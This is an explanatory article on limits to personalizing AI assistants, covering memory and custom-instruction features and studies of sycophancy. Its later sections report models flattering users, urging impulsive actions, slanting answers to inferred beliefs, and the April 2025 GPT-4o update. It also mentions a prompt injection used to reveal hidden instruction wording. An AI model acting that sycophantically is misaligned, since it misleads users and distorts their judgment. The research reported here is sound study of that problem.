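# How far AI assistants should be personalized to each user's preferences

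## What OpenAI asked and what personalization involves

In May 2023 OpenAI, which makes the AI assistant ChatGPT, asked how far the personalization of such assistants "to align with a user's tastes and preferences should go" and what "boundaries, if any, should exist in this process." Personalization means changing an assistant's answers to fit one user, whether the user asked for the change or the system inferred it. ChatGPT did almost none of this at the time. It kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so a user who wanted short answers or vegetarian recipes had to say so every time. By late 2026 ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude could all carry information about a user between conversations, so questions that were partly hypothetical in 2023 now concern features in daily use.

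### The terms of the call

The question was one of eight in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a call for proposals issued on May 25. OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each. Each team was to design a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law, and test it with at least 500 participants. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then decides on an outcome through a transparent procedure. Teams could choose questions from the list or write their own. They had to publish their findings by October 20, 2023 and release their code under an open-source license.

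OpenAI described the experiments as not binding, "at least for now," and made no promise to act on the answers. It said the specific answers mattered less to it than progress in the process itself. A result from the program is therefore evidence of what some group of people thought after going through one team's procedure. OpenAI reported in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) that it had funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. One of them, Generative Social Choice, took up the personalization question.

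That question is loosely worded. "Tastes and preferences" clearly covers a liking for short answers and might also cover a liking for conservative economics, but OpenAI did not say which it meant. In the same call, it asked whether an assistant should by default reflect the median person in the world, in the user's country or in the user's demographic group, and whether answers touching on women's rights or LGBTQ rights should vary with the place of use. Those questions also concern personalization, and they are much harder than questions of taste. OpenAI had already said in February 2023 that users should be able to customize ChatGPT within limits set by society, so the question still open in May was where those limits lay.

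### How an assistant comes to fit a user

A language model, the kind of program that produces ChatGPT's replies, keeps no record of its users. Its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, are ordinarily the same for everyone. The prompt, which is all the text the model processes before it writes a reply, differs between users. It usually begins with the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and includes the conversation so far, up to the user's latest message. Most personalization in current products works by adding text about the user to the prompt.

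The simplest case is custom instructions, which a user writes once and the assistant applies to every conversation. OpenAI launched them on July 20, 2023, first for paying subscribers. *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2023) gives examples of their use, such as a teacher who no longer has to repeat that the class is third-grade science and a programmer who can rule out Python once. ChatGPT inserts the saved text into the prompt of each new conversation. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the wording around that text in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* (2023). OpenAI introduced the text to the model as a user profile, warned that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests, and directed the model to consider how closely each request related to it before answering. So even in this simple case, the model has to judge whether the user's instructions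 are relevant. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT might overlook instructions or apply them where the user had not intended.

The user can read these instructions in full and edit or delete them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the limit is now 1,500 characters on the two cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others, and changes apply immediately to all chats.

Memory is information about a user kept from earlier conversations and supplied to the model in later ones. OpenAI began testing it with a small share of users on February 13, 2024, and opened it to free users generally that September, according to updates in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In this first version, ChatGPT could write a short note, or "saved memory," when a user said "remember this" or just mentioned a detail, such as having a toddler who loves jellyfish. Willison's *Memory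 and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explains that OpenAI gave the model a tool named "bio," that the model sent it details worth keeping, and that these notes then appeared in the prompt of later conversations. Users could view the list and delete single notes, but deleting a chat did not delete the notes saved from it.

On April 10, 2025, OpenAI went further and let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations, including those from which it had saved no notes. Free users got a lighter version on June 3. OpenAI later explained in *Dreaming* that a background process works through many chats and writes a running synthesis of what seems useful, without being asked to remember anything. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a stronger version on June 4, 2026, the day OpenAI released it. This version also revises old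 entries as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. OpenAI's example of the problem was a user who comes home, asks for takeout, and gets a list of places in Singapore.

Anthropic uses a different technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, alongside its own memory feature. When a paying Claude user asks about an earlier discussion, Claude searches the stored chats and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the search appears in the conversation as a visible step, with links to the original chats. The user can therefore check the original passages, whereas with a synthesis they see at best the system's summary of them.

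Selectable personalities let the user choose a ready-made manner for the assistant. ChatGPT offers Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Separate controls, described in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turn warmth, enthusiasm, emoji and the use of headers and lists up or down. The model presumably receives a block of prewritten text. Anthropic, at least, treats presets and written instructions as interchangeable. When it announced the removal of Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets in *Styles are moving to skills*, it told users they could describe the same behavior in their own instructions. ChatGPT users can switch personalities at any time but cannot choose the wording behind them. OpenAI states that the choice does not affect the model's abilities or safety rules and does not carry over into code or email drafts. A saved memory that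 the user wants seriousness can override the chosen personality.

A developer could also personalize the model itself by training it on one user's feedback. Companies already train assistants on ratings from people who compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant's parameters so that it produces more answers like those. The ratings usually come from many people, and everyone gets the same resulting model. To fit one person, the developer would learn that person's preferences separately and adjust, for example, a small set of extra parameters for that account. The preferences would be stored in those parameters without adding anything to the prompt. The user could not read the parameters and could change them only by giving more feedback or starting over.

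The personalization settings that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer do not work this way. OpenAI does train on personal data, but it pools that data across users. It may use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user of a personal account opts out, and it uses custom instructions to teach models to adapt to such instructions "without overdoing it." This training changes how the assistant behaves by default, when nobody has asked for anything different.

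### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer in late 2026

All three assistants now combine written instructions with memory. They differ in where the memory comes from and how much of it the user can inspect.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. It can also shape web searches, for instance by adding a user's location or diet to a restaurant query. Google has more of its own services to connect. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a feature that links Gemini to Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. For each prompt, the system determines whether instructions, past chats or app data would help. As of July 2026, the feature was an optional beta for adults with personal accounts, and Google did not offer it in the European Economic Area,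 Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. In February, Google had begun extending the use of past chats to free Gemini users outside Europe, 9to5Google (2026) reported.

Claude builds its memory from chats and from longer tasks users give it. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company extended memory to free users on March 2, 2026, and on July 10 replaced a daily summary with separate entries that Claude updates during the conversation. Memory is on by default for individual plans. Users can also write instructions for their whole account or for a single project, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*.

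Anthropic gives users the fullest view of what its system has stored. It says that everything in Claude's memory appears in a list of topics, each of which the user can open, edit or delete. ChatGPT users get a summary that they can correct, and a "Sources" list may appear under a reply. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can leave things out and that the list may not show every factor behind a response. Removing a fact from ChatGPT can take some work, because it may be stored in a saved note, the original chat, a file and a connected app. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact but does not delete its source. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

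Gemini users can edit or delete each item they have saved, such as the fact that they do not own a car. Gemini usually labels a reply that used this information, though Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini got from a connected app to delete every chat that contains it.

Anthropic is also the most explicit about sensitive matters. Since August 25, 2026, Claude's memory has left out health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user switches them on. This default can exclude useful details. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which counts as a sensitive topic, so Claude will not store it for meal planning until the user changes the setting. Claude's memory leaves out some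 subjects, such as criminal history and immigration status, whatever the user chooses. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from storing sensitive details, such as those about health, unless the user explicitly asked.

A user can take a profile from one company to another. Google's *Make the switch* provides a prompt to paste into a rival assistant, which writes a summary of the user's preferences. The user then pastes that summary into Gemini. This works because the profile is ordinary text.

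### What changes, and at whose request

Suppose two people ask an assistant whether the minimum wage should rise. The assistant could personalize the manner of its answers, by being brief with one person and chatty with the other. It could personalize the viewpoint, meaning the considerations and values each answer puts first, by leading with workers' incomes for the first person and the costs to small employers for the second. Or it could personalize the factual content, by giving the two people different estimates of how many jobs would be lost.

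Factual answers can reasonably differ between users when the right answer depends on their circumstances, such as the equipment they own. In an example from *Dreaming*, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash metering underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long compatibility checklist, and with memory it names a flash trigger that fits the user's camera housing. But whether ants farm fungi doesn't depend on who is asking, so if two users get contradictory answers to that question, at least one answer is wrong.

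Choosing a style in the settings menu can also affect the substance of an answer. OpenAI illustrates its personalities with sample answers to the same questions. Asked whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, Default answers "Technically… maybe" and Candid answers "not really." All seven personalities agree in their answers about ants, but only Quirky adds the factual claim that ants were already farming while dinosaurs were alive. OpenAI picked these examples as illustrations, and they are not test results, but they show how a choice of style can shift a verdict slightly or add a claim that the plainer versions do not make.

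The other distinction is whether the user explicitly requests the change or the system infers it. Custom instructions are explicit, while a synthesis of past chats is largely inferred. A system can infer a preference from a fact the user stated, or infer the fact itself from a run of questions or an email. In OpenAI's sorting of preferences, "Don't bring up Stan again" is an instruction and "I'm vegetarian" states a constraint, but "I live near San Francisco" also counts, as an implicit preference for local suggestions. Users are unlikely to object to local restaurant suggestions, but a system could infer political preferences from an address in the same way, and a user who volunteered the address requested neither kind of personalization.

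The two distinctions matter most in combination. Someone who asks for a Catholic view of a moral question knows that the answer will lean that way. If an assistant infers from old chats that a user is Catholic and leads with that view unasked, the user may well assume that everyone gets the same answer. Anthropic's default against storing religion or politics in memory prevents an assistant from drawing on old chats in this way, though the current conversation can still reveal that a user is Catholic.

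## The main views on where the limits should lie

Few people mind an assistant that remembers they like short answers. Disagreement starts when personalization affects the viewpoint or facts in an answer, especially if the user never asked for it. Four positions on the limits have serious defenders. They partly overlap, and OpenAI has argued for two of them at different times.

### Wide user choice within limits set by society

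OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (February 2023) treats the assistant as a tool for the individual. OpenAI accepted that a customizable ChatGPT would produce answers that other people, including its own staff, might strongly disagree with.

Somebody has to decide how an assistant handles abortion or immigration. The main argument is that if one company decides for all its users, a few employees gain influence over what a very large number of people read. OpenAI wrote that making all these decisions alone, or building "a single, monolithic AI system," would break the promise in its Charter to "avoid undue concentration of power." It proposed giving users more choice, and it also proposed public input on the defaults and the outer limits, since no single user can set limits for everyone else.

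Research on pluralistic alignment, the design of AI to serve people whose values differ, gives this position a firmer theoretical basis. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question in one reply (the Overton window is the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable). A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective the user names. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked the same question many times, gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of a country's adults think eating meat is wrong, the Overton model explains both sides to everybody, the steerable model argues the vegetarian side for a user who requests it, and the distributional model calls meat-eating wrong in about 30% of its replies.

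Only steerable pluralism is a form of personalization. Overton pluralism is an alternative that gives everyone the same broad answer, but current models are not very good at producing one. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) had about 1,200 Americans judge how well eight models represented their views. On average, the models covered only around 35% to 41% of the distinct viewpoints. Defenders of user choice can argue that people have good reason to want steering when the default answer omits their views, though one could equally conclude that developers should broaden the default.

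The main objection, which OpenAI raised itself, is that extreme customization would risk malicious uses and "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs." Sycophantic AIs tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The reply is that people already choose their newspapers and friends, and that the alternative is a company choosing for them. This is a fair answer about values but a weaker one about facts, because OpenAI did not say in 2023 whether the limits set by society included a requirement of accuracy. It also did not say which society would set the limits, or how.

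### Layered limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed a structure for those missing limits. They first argued that no assistant was neutral to begin with, because companies had trained their models on ratings from small groups of paid workers, typically fewer than 100 people and mostly in the United States. In one dataset, five contractors had supplied half the ratings, and in another, about 20 workers had supplied 80%. Kirk and colleagues called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and described the result as implicit personalization, because the model was already fitted to the raters rather than the user.

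They expected companies to move to explicit personalization, which they defined broadly to cover communication style, information about the user, and the user's values or ideology. Many of the benefits they listed come with a risk. A more useful assistant can also encourage over-reliance, and a more empathetic one is easier to mistake for a person. Users gain control over how the model behaves, but they have to do unpaid work giving feedback, and the system may profile them by making assumptions from a few traits.

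One argument for setting limits beyond those users choose for themselves is that personalization affects society as a whole. Personalized models could serve groups that current models represent poorly and could raise productivity at work. But if many people's assistants reinforce their biases, society may become more polarized, which would also harm people who never chose such an assistant. Economists call this a negative externality, and it is a reason for regulation even if every user is satisfied with their assistant.

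Kirk and colleagues proposed setting the limits in three tiers. Tier One contains national or international restrictions that neither companies nor users can remove. In Tier Two, the company may add its own restrictions or requirements, and in Tier Three, users tailor the model within those limits. For example, a legislature might forbid help with incitement to violence, a company might add a ban on impersonating living politicians, and a user might ask for a Catholic perspective in plain English.

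A critic can object that the tiers determine who may set a limit but not where it should lie. A government could use Tier One to impose a political line, and a cautious company could fill Tier Two with so many rules that users have little left to choose. Legislation is also slow, and until it passes, the company decides nearly everything. Kirk and colleagues noted that the United Kingdom had not passed its Online Safety Bill more than a decade after social media platforms appeared (it did so later in 2023).

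One defense of the framework is that people legitimately disagree about values, so a single detailed answer from researchers would let a small group decide for everyone, as happens with crowdworkers. Separate tiers at least make clear who is responsible for each rule. This answers the complaint that the framework is vague, but it does not protect users from a government that writes bad rules.

### Manner may adapt, truthfulness may not drift

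The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models are meant to behave, divides up what personalization may change by giving every principle a level of authority. "Root" principles bind everyone. OpenAI sets the "system" rules, which neither developers nor users can change. Below these are the "developer" and "user" levels, and then "guidelines" at the bottom. OpenAI first published the document on May 8, 2024, as a set of objectives, rules and defaults, and has revised it seven times since.

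For personalization, the important boundary is between user-level defaults and guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the model can override a guideline, such as one on tone, based on what it infers the user wants. For example, a user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override, because OpenAI thinks they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes." Requiring users to ask for a different factual stance keeps the change visible.

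Under the October 2025 version, the model should favor the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should generally present the context and the competing views without taking a stance. The facts in its answer should not depend on how a user phrases the question, and it should not agree with an opinion just because the user states it. But if a user asks for an argument for any side, the model should write it.

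In the same version, OpenAI (2025) made a stricter-sounding commitment for ChatGPT and its other consumer products. Customization, personalization and localization "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level," except where the law requires local changes. The objectivity rule is above that level, so the commitment seems to forbid what the March account allows. The two are consistent if the commitment covers changes the products make on the user's behalf, based on memory, location or a preset, and not changes the user directly asks for. The objectivity rule supports this reading, because OpenAI gave it user-level authority so that users and developers could set preferred viewpoints. For ChatGPT, OpenAI also warned specifically against bias introduced by third parties.

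On this reading, memory can influence whatever the guidelines cover, including some content. If memory shows that a user follows the San Francisco Giants, ChatGPT may assume that a question about "the giants" means that team and not the New York one. But memory cannot move the model from a balanced account of abortion to a partisan one. Custom instructions are harder to classify because they are both the user's explicit words and an obvious form of customization, and the commitment makes no exception for them.

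On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, removing most of the detailed style rules and leaving style to users' preferences. The boundary described above did not change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the "red line" principles, including the October 2025 commitment, unchanged. Only explicit instructions can still override user-level principles, while implicit ones can still override guidelines. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

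The new version also says much more about memory. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, lists the main rules:

- The model should not use a remembered fact merely because it is available.
- It should not turn a one-time request into a lasting preference.
- It should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred, and an inferred preference may never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.
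- It should answer questions about how it used context fully and correctly.

OpenAI says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. Mowshowitz reads the new guidance as telling the model to use context silently or naturally where possible, so a user may have to suspect personalization before asking about it.

One objection is that publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of whether models follow their developers' published specifications, gives an example in which GPT-4.1 offered a user unrealistic guarantees despite a rule to be "rationally optimistic." OpenAI replies that a public target lets outsiders tell faults from intended behavior. In March 2026, it released its own compliance tests.

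Manner and substance are hard to separate, because an answer can contain only true sentences and still mislead through what it puts first or leaves out. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways a model could wrongly steer a user. But a request for brevity forces the model to omit something, and brevity is the kind of preference it may infer. The rule therefore works better against open changes of position than against small changes of emphasis. Experiments can test whether a warmer or more familiar manner also makes answers less accurate.

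### Considered interests before momentary tastes

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to attend to a person's immediate request, the goals behind it, and their long-term well-being. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude should just write it. But if they have said they want to improve their own skills, simply handing over the code may serve them badly. Anthropic contrasts this approach with media built to hold people's attention, which can satisfy short-term impulses at their expense.

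Some academic work supports this starting point. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor stand-in for values and that developers should align assistants with standards suited to their social role. A good tutor or doctor, for example, does more than satisfy immediate wishes. *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) observes that a person's preferences can change through repeated contact with an assistant. This is a serious difficulty for wide user choice, because if an assistant has helped to form a taste, satisfying that taste is weak evidence that it serves the user well.

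The obvious objection to acting on what a user would want on reflection is that it is paternalistic, since in a conversation a model built by a company has to judge what that is. OpenAI writes in its October 2026 text, which Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse."

Anthropic treats respect for autonomy as part of caring about someone. Under its constitution, Claude should avoid moralizing and condescension, and should generally err on the side of a person's freedom when they choose a legal activity that endangers only themselves. Claude is also supposed to judge what is good for users by their own considered views, not by Anthropic's idea of a good life. An assistant can often learn those views by asking.

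OpenAI now recommends much the same thing. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions of the Model Spec, describes an example in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. In the approved response, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding. Placing the order without comment would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would take it too far.

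The reply to the charge of paternalism is convincing in cases like this, where the user has stated a goal and the model can ask a short question. It is less convincing when the model has to choose which facts to emphasize, because it makes that choice without consulting anyone. The two companies also differ in method. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules of action and Claude's constitution as an appeal to character and virtue. Relying on character may work better in situations that nobody foresaw, but users can more easily check whether a model has followed a rule.

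### A supporter of tariffs asks about prices

Suppose an assistant's memory records that a user supports tariffs, and the user asks whether tariffs raise prices. Part of the answer is fairly clear. *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (Amiti, Redding and Weinstein, 2019) found that American buyers bore nearly the whole cost of the 2018 US tariffs. Whether a tariff raises the general price level is harder to answer, and whether its benefits justify the cost depends partly on values.

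If users had wide choice, the user could set up an assistant that always argues for tariffs, and it could open with the factories they might protect. OpenAI's 2023 post is about settings that users choose, so it gives little support for an assistant that does this based only on its memory of the user. The post also doesn't address whether the assistant could play down the effect on prices. A developer who preferred Overton pluralism would ignore the memory and give this user the same range of views as everyone else.

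With layered limits, how far an assistant can be personalized depends on the company. If no law governs how chatbots discuss trade policy, one provider could allow answers fitted to a user's ideology and another could forbid them, and both would comply with the framework. Both providers still have a reason for caution, because Kirk and colleagues warn that personalization can reinforce users' biases, and an answer that flatters a tariff supporter's existing opinion does this on a small scale.

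Under the Model Spec, the remembered opinion may not change the answer's stance or what it says about prices. ChatGPT could still use memory to shorten the answer, or to add a relevant example if the user imports steel parts. If the user asks for the best case for tariffs, ChatGPT should write it. Read strictly, the March 2026 account allows more, because it also treats truthfulness as a default that an explicit instruction can override. But OpenAI's example is mild, with a user knowingly asking for invented statistics for a satirical article.

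Anthropic's constitution is stricter on this last point. Claude may write a one-sided essay on request, since both it and the user know the essay is one-sided, but it should basically never sincerely assert something it believes to be false, even to a user who would prefer to hear it. Claude should therefore give the tariff supporter the same facts about prices as anyone else. It might use the remembered opinion to address the user's likely reasons for supporting tariffs, such as jobs or national security, and to include evidence that a thoughtful supporter would want. With Anthropic's default settings, however, Claude's memory would not contain the opinion.

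None of the four positions openly defends telling the tariff supporter something false because the assistant guessed that it would please them. The remaining disputes are over whether an assistant that adapts to its user can stay accurate and balanced in practice, whatever the rules require, and whether the user, the company, the government or the wider public should decide how far it adapts.

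## Whether personalization makes assistants more agreeable and one-sided

An assistant that knows what each user believes can please them by matching its answers to their beliefs, which an assistant that gives everyone the same answer cannot do. To see when this becomes a problem, suppose a company trains its assistant to win users' approval. A user's approval of an answer equals the answer's accuracy score plus a bonus, *a*, if the answer matches what the user already believes. A true answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and a false one scores 0.6, since a false answer can still be clear and partly useful. Half the users hold the true belief and half hold the false one.

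If the model cannot distinguish the two groups, either answer gets the bonus from half the users. The true answer averages 1.0 + *a*/2 and the false one 0.6 + *a*/2, so the true answer scores 0.4 higher however large the bonus is. If the model can identify a mistaken user, the true answer scores 1.0 with that user and the false one 0.6 + *a*, so the false answer scores higher whenever *a* exceeds 0.4. Users who were already right get the true answer in both cases, so only the mistaken users are worse off.

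The result depends partly on the even split. If 80% of users share the mistake, a false answer given to everyone wins once *a* exceeds about 0.67, so an assistant can flatter the majority without personalizing its answers. Sycophancy doesn't require memory either, because users reveal beliefs in their questions. Memory adds to the problem by supplying beliefs the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation.

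*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people favor more agreeable answers in three datasets of human ratings. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and the margin was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading model judged invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The preference for agreeable answers seems to depend a good deal on whom a developer asks and how.

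### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that gave users' approval more weight. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

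The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

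Before launch, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

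OpenAI had changed the default for everyone, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of fitting answers to one person. It does suggest that the approval bonus can affect a real product. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also wrote that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference." That is an argument for more personalization, but whether personalization would reduce sycophancy depends on how the assistant uses the information it gets.

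### What personalization does to the answers

The most realistic test used real conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, with a memory profile based on them, or with unrelated synthetic chats. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

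With a memory profile, the rate rose by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had started at 30%. It rose by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A student's raw conversations had much smaller effects on these three models. Llama 4 Scout's rate did not change significantly with a profile, but it rose by 25 points with real conversations and by 15 with synthetic ones that contained nothing about the user. GPT 5.1's rate did not change significantly with either a profile or a student's conversations.

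The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. They could not test the memory features of commercial products, because companies do not give outside researchers the same access to those features as to the models. The 45-point figure therefore applies to one method of building memory, and Gemini's own memory feature might do better or worse.

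The same study measured whether a model's political explanations reflected the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each described a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as abortion, taxes and trade, and the students rated how closely each description matched their own politics. Adding the conversation history made no significant difference on average. The match became closer only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. When the inference was very accurate, the rating rose by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This fits the invented example, in which a model needs information about a user's belief before it can cater to it. The study also resembles the case of the tariff supporter, because the students had not asked for a political slant.

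A larger experiment found smaller effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with an invented user, and measured how often the replies failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. A long stretch of unrelated science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so prompt length alone does not make models more agreeable, despite the result for Llama 4 Scout. Personal conversation raised the rate by about two points even when it came from a different invented user.

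In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied three effects separately. They gave 13 models a user profile, passages from invented past chats, both, or neither.

- For irrelevant personalization, they asked questions whose answers do not depend on the user, such as school mathematics problems. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 according to how far it dragged in personal details.
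- For preference narrowing, they paired 50 personas with 100 requests for advice and pooled the models' suggestions, which gave about 20 options per request. They then identified the options that would be useful to each persona and measured what share of these a reply included.
- For sycophancy, they used Reddit posts by people whom the forum had judged to be at fault, along with synthetic questions on which the user had a stated preference. A judge model scored how far the personalized reply had moved toward the user compared with a general one.

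When assistants had both the profile and the past chats, average scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points on scales of 0 to 100. The share of useful options, for example, dropped from about 81% to 40%. When the researchers reversed a preference stated in the profile, 94.8% of replies switched sides. This is strong evidence that the profile was causing the slant.

Most of these large changes were in what the replies mentioned and which way they leaned, rather than in accuracy. On standard test questions with known answers, a profile reduced accuracy by at most 4.3%. Some narrowing is the purpose of personalization, since four suitable suggestions may serve a user better than eight. But the useful options a model omitted varied with the user's gender, age and health, which is harder to defend.

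Much of the difference between the two studies comes from what they measured. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, some Claude models almost never agreed inappropriately, whereas Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 49 to about 1 on their sycophancy scale once it had a profile. A model can lean toward a user's preferences without endorsing a claim that needs correcting. The evidence that personalization slants answers is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it makes them false.

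*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT matched its responses to the account owner's inferred political views, even when the user had not adjusted the prompt. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varied a user's stated opinion and identity independently, and warned that a model may infer a political stance from an identity label alone. The assistant would then be catering to a stereotype, and the user might not hold that view.

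Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed in a 2026 *Nature* paper, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This complicates the idea that an assistant may freely adapt its manner as long as the substance of its answers stays fixed. A preset that only adds text to the prompt might not have the same effect.

### What agreeable answers do to people

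These findings concern what models write. The evidence on whether reading it worsens people's judgment is more mixed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those given an affirming chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those given a critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. A friendly tone made no significant difference to these judgments, so the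 endorsement itself changed people's minds.

Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Many called the affirming chatbot "objective" or "fair," which suggests that people cannot easily tell when an assistant is taking their side.

However, the study compared two sharply opposed chatbots. In its preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse. There was no neutral chatbot and no group without advice. The affirming version endorsed people about as often as commercial models do, so the critical version was the unusual one. The experiments show that affirmation and criticism have different effects, but not that consulting an ordinary assistant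 leaves people worse off than consulting nobody.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison group that got no advice. Its 1,500 participants made decisions in areas such as investing, charitable giving and public policy, on tasks drawn at random from a set of 30. Each participant said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that did not. Even so, it moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82.3% had predicted that it would push these people further apart.

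The researchers attribute this to the chatbot supplying enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, it made decisions more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the movement toward the middle largely disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chatbot.

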